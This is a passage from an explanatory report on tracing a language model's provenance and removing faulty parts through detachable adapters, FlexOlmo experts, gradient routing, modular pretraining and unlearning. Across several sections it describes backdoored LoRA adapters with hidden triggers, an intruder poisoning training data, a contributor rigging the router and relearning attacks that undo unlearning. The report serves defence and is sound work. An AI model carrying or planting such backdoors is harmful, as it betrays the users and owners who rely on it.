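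A useful provenance record would list the base model and its exact version, every organization that trained it further, the main sources of data, and any model that wrote, selected or graded that data. It would also include a dated hash of the finished weights. If the intruder broke in on March 10 and the substitute's hash dates from February, the substitute cannot have inherited the change. A model finished in April might have inherited it if its developer trained it on the altered model's answers.

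These records are reliable only if the supplier is honest, and companies that rent out closed models may refuse to provide them. A buyer can partly check for a common origin by comparing how the models behave. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. Such a close match does not prove a common origin, but a buyer who finds one should ask the supplier to explain it before treating the models as alternatives.

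An owner with access to the weights can also check them for inherited traits. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, train student models on different datasets from one teacher model and look for a weight change that all the students share. In their tests, this revealed inherited animal preferences without the researchers specifying what to look for. The method assumes that teacher and student have the same base model, and a customer who only rents a model cannot use it.

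The city might also find that every substitute good enough for the job is built on the same faulty base model. It would then have to go back to using clerks, accept a weaker model built on a different base, or try to remove the fault from the model itself.

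## Removing part of a model instead of the whole

A city that has no sound substitute for its model might prefer to remove the faulty part and keep the rest. Whether it can depends mostly on how the developer trained the model.

### Why most models do not come apart

During training, a program compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual word, calculates how a small change to each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts the weights. It repeats this for each batch of text, so a contract, a poem and a recipe all change the same weights. No label shows which weights hold the model's knowledge of cleaning contracts, and a single behavior may depend on thousands of weights that other behaviors depend on too.

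Some models are hard to divide by subject even though they are built from separate parts. A mixture-of-experts model has many small networks, called experts, in each layer, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) tested a standard model with 128 experts per layer. Accuracy on a subject fell by about 10 points when they kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to it, and by about 15 points when they kept only an eighth. The experts had mostly specialized in kinds of words, such as prepositions and definite articles, which every subject uses.

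The researchers then trained a second model, requiring all the words in a document to use experts from one shared pool. Its experts ended up grouped by topic, such as health or US politics, and removing all but an eighth of them lowered its score by only about 3 points. The complete model did about as well as the standard one on most tests, though somewhat worse on school math problems. Developers can therefore make a model divisible, but they have to do most of that work during training.

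Even this result shows only that the math experts can do math without the others. To remove a fault in the model's math, the owner would also need to know that the other experts can't do math without them.

### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of added weights that an owner can detach. Training with LoRA produces adapters of this kind. If *W* is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model uses:

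*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, *B* is 4,096 × 8, and *A* is 8 × 4,096, training changes only the 65,536 numbers in *A* and *B*, compared with 16.8 million in *W*. Removing *BA* restores the original model exactly. This eliminates any fault the adapter's trainer introduced, along with the skill the owner wanted from the adapter, but leaves the base model's own faults in place.

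Many owners use adapters made by strangers. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a user who downloads an adapter from a public site, cannot verify who trained it or on what data, and merges it with a base model. An attacker can publish an adapter that does its advertised job well but has a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Merging makes the adapter harder to remove because the user then stores only the merged weights, *W*′. Keeping the original base model lets the owner detach the adapter later.

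Researchers are also working on ways to screen and repair adapters. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) proposes checking adapters from their weights alone, before anyone runs them. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) corrects a suspect adapter without touching the base model. Preparing a correction takes less than 20 seconds, and the method suppressed backdoors from five kinds of attack while preserving normal performance. Repair makes sense when the adapter's skill is expensive to replace. If the owner knows the adapter's maker is dishonest, detaching the adapter is safer, because the repair may fail against a kind of attack it wasn't tested on.

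### FlexOlmo

FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, applies the idea of detachable weights to much larger parts. It is meant to let organizations contribute to a shared model without handing over their data, and withdraw later. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) started with a 7-billion-weight model they had trained on a trillion tokens of public web text, then simulated seven data owners with collections such as news, math and Reddit posts.

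Each owner takes a copy of the public model and adds a second expert, which starts out identical to the public one. The owner trains only this new expert, on 50 billion tokens of its own data. The public expert stays fixed, and so do the attention layers, which relate the words in a text to each other. Because every new expert trains alongside the same fixed public expert, the new experts also work reasonably well together. When the researchers skipped this step in a version with four experts, its average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

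Each owner also trains a row of numbers for the router, starting from the average embedding of its documents. The router multiplies this row with the numbers that represent the current token to get a score for the expert. To merge the experts, the researchers put them side by side and stack their rows, so nobody needs access to all the data. The layer's output is then a weighted sum:

*y* = Σ *w*ᵢ *M*ᵢ(*x*)

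Here *x* is the token, *M*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the weight the router gives that expert. Each weight is proportional to *e* raised to the power of that expert's score. The following example has three experts, all in use.

| Expert | Score | Share of the output | Share without the news expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1 | 24% | 73% |
| News | 2 | 67% | – |
| Math | 0 | 9% | 27% |

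An owner can leave out the news expert by deleting its network and its row. The other experts take over its share without further training. The full FlexOlmo has eight experts and uses the four with the highest scores for each token, so if one of those four is missing, the expert with the next-highest score replaces it.

The combined model did much better than the public one. Branch-Train-Merge, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, averages the outputs of separately trained models.

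| Model | Average score | Math | Writing news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 42.4 | 8.2 | 76.0 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 47.6 | 23.1 | 73.6 |
| FlexOlmo | 52.4 | 48.5 | 80.7 |

When the researchers left out the news expert, the score for writing news fell and scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed. An owner would want this result, but news was an easy test because the public model scored 76.0 without any added experts, so removing one could not lower the score much. Leaving out the math expert would have been more informative, because nearly all of FlexOlmo's ability in math came from the added experts.

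### Whether any influence remains

Shi and colleagues designed FlexOlmo so that removing an expert "guarantees complete removal" of its data. In the simplest version, training on the news collection changed only the news expert and its router row, so deleting both removes every weight the collection changed.

The researchers also tested whether the models would reproduce their training data. They took 10,000 documents from the math collection, gave each model the first 32 tokens of each document, and generated ten continuations. The math expert's model produced a near-copy of 1.6 percent of the documents, and FlexOlmo with the math expert produced one for 0.7 percent. The rate was 0.1 percent for the public model, which was not trained on the collection, apparently because some openings have only one obvious continuation. The researchers did not test FlexOlmo without its math expert, but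 its rate should be close to the public model's.

The guarantee that leaving out an expert removes its data's influence is weaker for the best-scoring version. After merging the experts, the researchers trained that version's router a little further on public text that resembled each owner's collection. They found this text with classifiers trained partly on the collections themselves. If an owner later leaves out the news expert, the other experts' rows in the router still carry adjustments from that training. The remaining influence is probably tiny, and an owner who wants none can use the version without this step, which scores 1.1 points lower on average.

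The guarantee also covers a collection of documents rather than the information in them. If a newspaper withdraws its articles, the model may still contain the same facts from Reddit or the public web.

Keeping experts separate becomes harder in the later stages of training, when a model learns to follow instructions and use tools. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, found that FlexOlmo's method of keeping the shared layers fixed did not work there. An expert for using tools scored 20.3 with those layers fixed and 46.4 when it could change some of them. The researchers therefore let each expert change shared layers, then averaged the resulting versions of those layers. Removing an expert from such a model leaves its contribution in the averaged layers. An owner who kept every version could average them again without that expert's version and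 retrain the router, which needs only 5 percent of the instruction data.

The same study offers the best evidence that developers can upgrade one part of a model separately. A newer coding expert raised the coding score from 33.4 to 49.9, while every other category changed by less than 2 points. But anyone able to remove experts could also remove protections, such as the safety expert that raised the safety score from 74.9 to 94.0 when it was added.

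### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

FlexOlmo uses a separate training run for each owner's data. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) showed how to separate knowledge by topic within a single run. The developer reserves some weights for a topic in advance. When the model trains on a text about that topic, the training program blocks most of the text's changes to the other weights, so the model learns the topic mainly in the reserved ones. Setting the reserved weights to zero after training removes much of what the model learned about the topic.

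Leaving such texts out of the training data would be simpler, but developers never find them all. Gradient routing handles the missed texts better, because once the reserved weights specialize in a topic, unlabeled texts on that topic tend to change those weights too. In one experiment, the researchers routed only the word "California" to one position in the model's internal numbers. The words most closely associated with that position later included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which nobody had labeled.

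In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used an improved version to confine biology knowledge to reserved weights in a small model trained on Wikipedia. After removing those weights, they measured how much further training the model needed to match an ordinary model's knowledge of biology. It needed 92 million tokens of biology text, as much as a model trained without articles on biology or related subjects. A model that had unlearned biology after training needed only 13 million. The method made training about 5 percent less efficient.

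In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) put each topic in its own module. They trained models on 48 kinds of children's stories and made four of these kinds removable. The scores below are fractions of an ordinary training run. A score of 0.78 means the model did as well as an ordinary model that had completed 78 percent of its training.

| Method | Stories to keep | Removed stories | Removed stories after further training |
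|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on them | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Removable modules | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters on a fixed base | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The modules performed almost exactly like a model that had never seen the removed stories, while a little further training nearly reversed the unlearning. Adapters look best at removal partly because the models that used them were weaker at everything. Removing data does not remove an ability that the model can learn from the remaining data. Even the model that had never seen one kind of story scored 0.78 on it, because it learned most of what it needed from the other kinds.

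In a larger test on subjects such as virology and cybersecurity, the researchers labeled only half the training data. The modules then held removed subjects to 0.60, compared with 0.85 for adapters or for leaving out the labeled texts. The approach worked in models with up to 5 billion weights, which is still small. Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation would last after a model is trained to follow instructions. The trouble with fixed layers at that stage gives reason to doubt it.

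The main limitation for an owner who distrusts a model is that the developer has to choose the removable topics before training. A developer can foresee that some users shouldn't have access to virology knowledge, but would find it much harder to foresee that an intruder will make the model favor one cleaning firm.

### Unlearning after training

Engineers can use unlearning without having planned for it before they trained the model. They train the finished model a little further, so that it does badly on examples of what it should forget but keeps its other abilities. This costs far less than training a new model.

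However, unlearning seems to mostly hide knowledge rather than remove it. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), further training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the dangerous abilities one model had supposedly lost. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites tests from 2024 in which leading methods let more than 88 percent of the knowledge return.

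The knowledge can also come back by accident. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) describes a model that had forgotten facts about some fictional authors and recovered them after training on questions about other authors. The new questions had the same sentence structure, which *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies as a hidden cause of such failures. If the city had its model unlearn a fault and then fine-tuned it on 5,000 answers written in the usual style, the fault might return. The city would have to test for it after every later round of training.

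Some newer methods look sturdier. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tests a method for removing certain visual knowledge from a model that handles images and text. After the model was retrained on a fifth of the removed material, its accuracy on that knowledge rose only from 29.3 to 30.6 percent. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the method's own developers and concerns one kind of knowledge.

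Unlearning also requires examples of what the model should forget. An owner who has seen a model invent clauses can collect examples of those. If someone has tampered with the model, the owner may not know what triggers the hidden behavior or what that behavior is, and so has no examples to train against.

### Repairing a compromised model

Partial removal works best when the owner knows which part to distrust, even if nobody knows what is wrong with it. Suppose six cities build a model the way FlexOlmo's developers did, each training an expert on its own contracts, and one city then discovers that an intruder altered its training data. The others can leave out that city's expert the same day. They don't have to find any backdoor trigger the intruder planted, because the altered data wasn't used to train the weights they keep. They lose only what the expert learned from that city's contracts.

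If the cities notice a fault without knowing its source, they can leave out each expert in turn and rerun the questions that failed. This takes six reruns, but it finds nothing if the fault depends on a trigger that none of the questions contains. They should also check how often the router uses each expert. Each city trains its own router row, so a dishonest city could probably make the router send almost every token to its own expert.

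None of this helps if the fault is in the public model at the center. Every expert began as a copy of that model and may have kept the same fault. Morrison and colleagues note that upgrading the central model currently means retraining all the experts. Training FlexOlmo's public model took three days on 512 Nvidia H100 processors, and that model is far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Most owners in this position would have to replace the whole model.

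A model with removable experts also costs more to run, even if nobody ever removes one. A FlexOlmo version with three experts needed 2.5 times as much computing per token as an ordinary model with 7 billion weights, although it scored higher. Adapters and reserved weights are much cheaper to run.

An owner also needs access to the weights, which a customer who rents a closed model doesn't have. With a closed model, the city could switch from its fine-tuned version back to the standard one. It would lose the fine-tuned version anyway when the supplier retired the base model. It would depend on the supplier for any other repair, and could check the result only by testing the model's answers. With an openly released model, the city could make the repairs itself.

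Repairing a model changes it, so the city has to revalidate it. Removing one part can therefore be faster than switching to a second, already tested model only if the city has also tested the reduced model in advance. For the model with six cities' experts, that would mean testing six more versions, each missing one expert.
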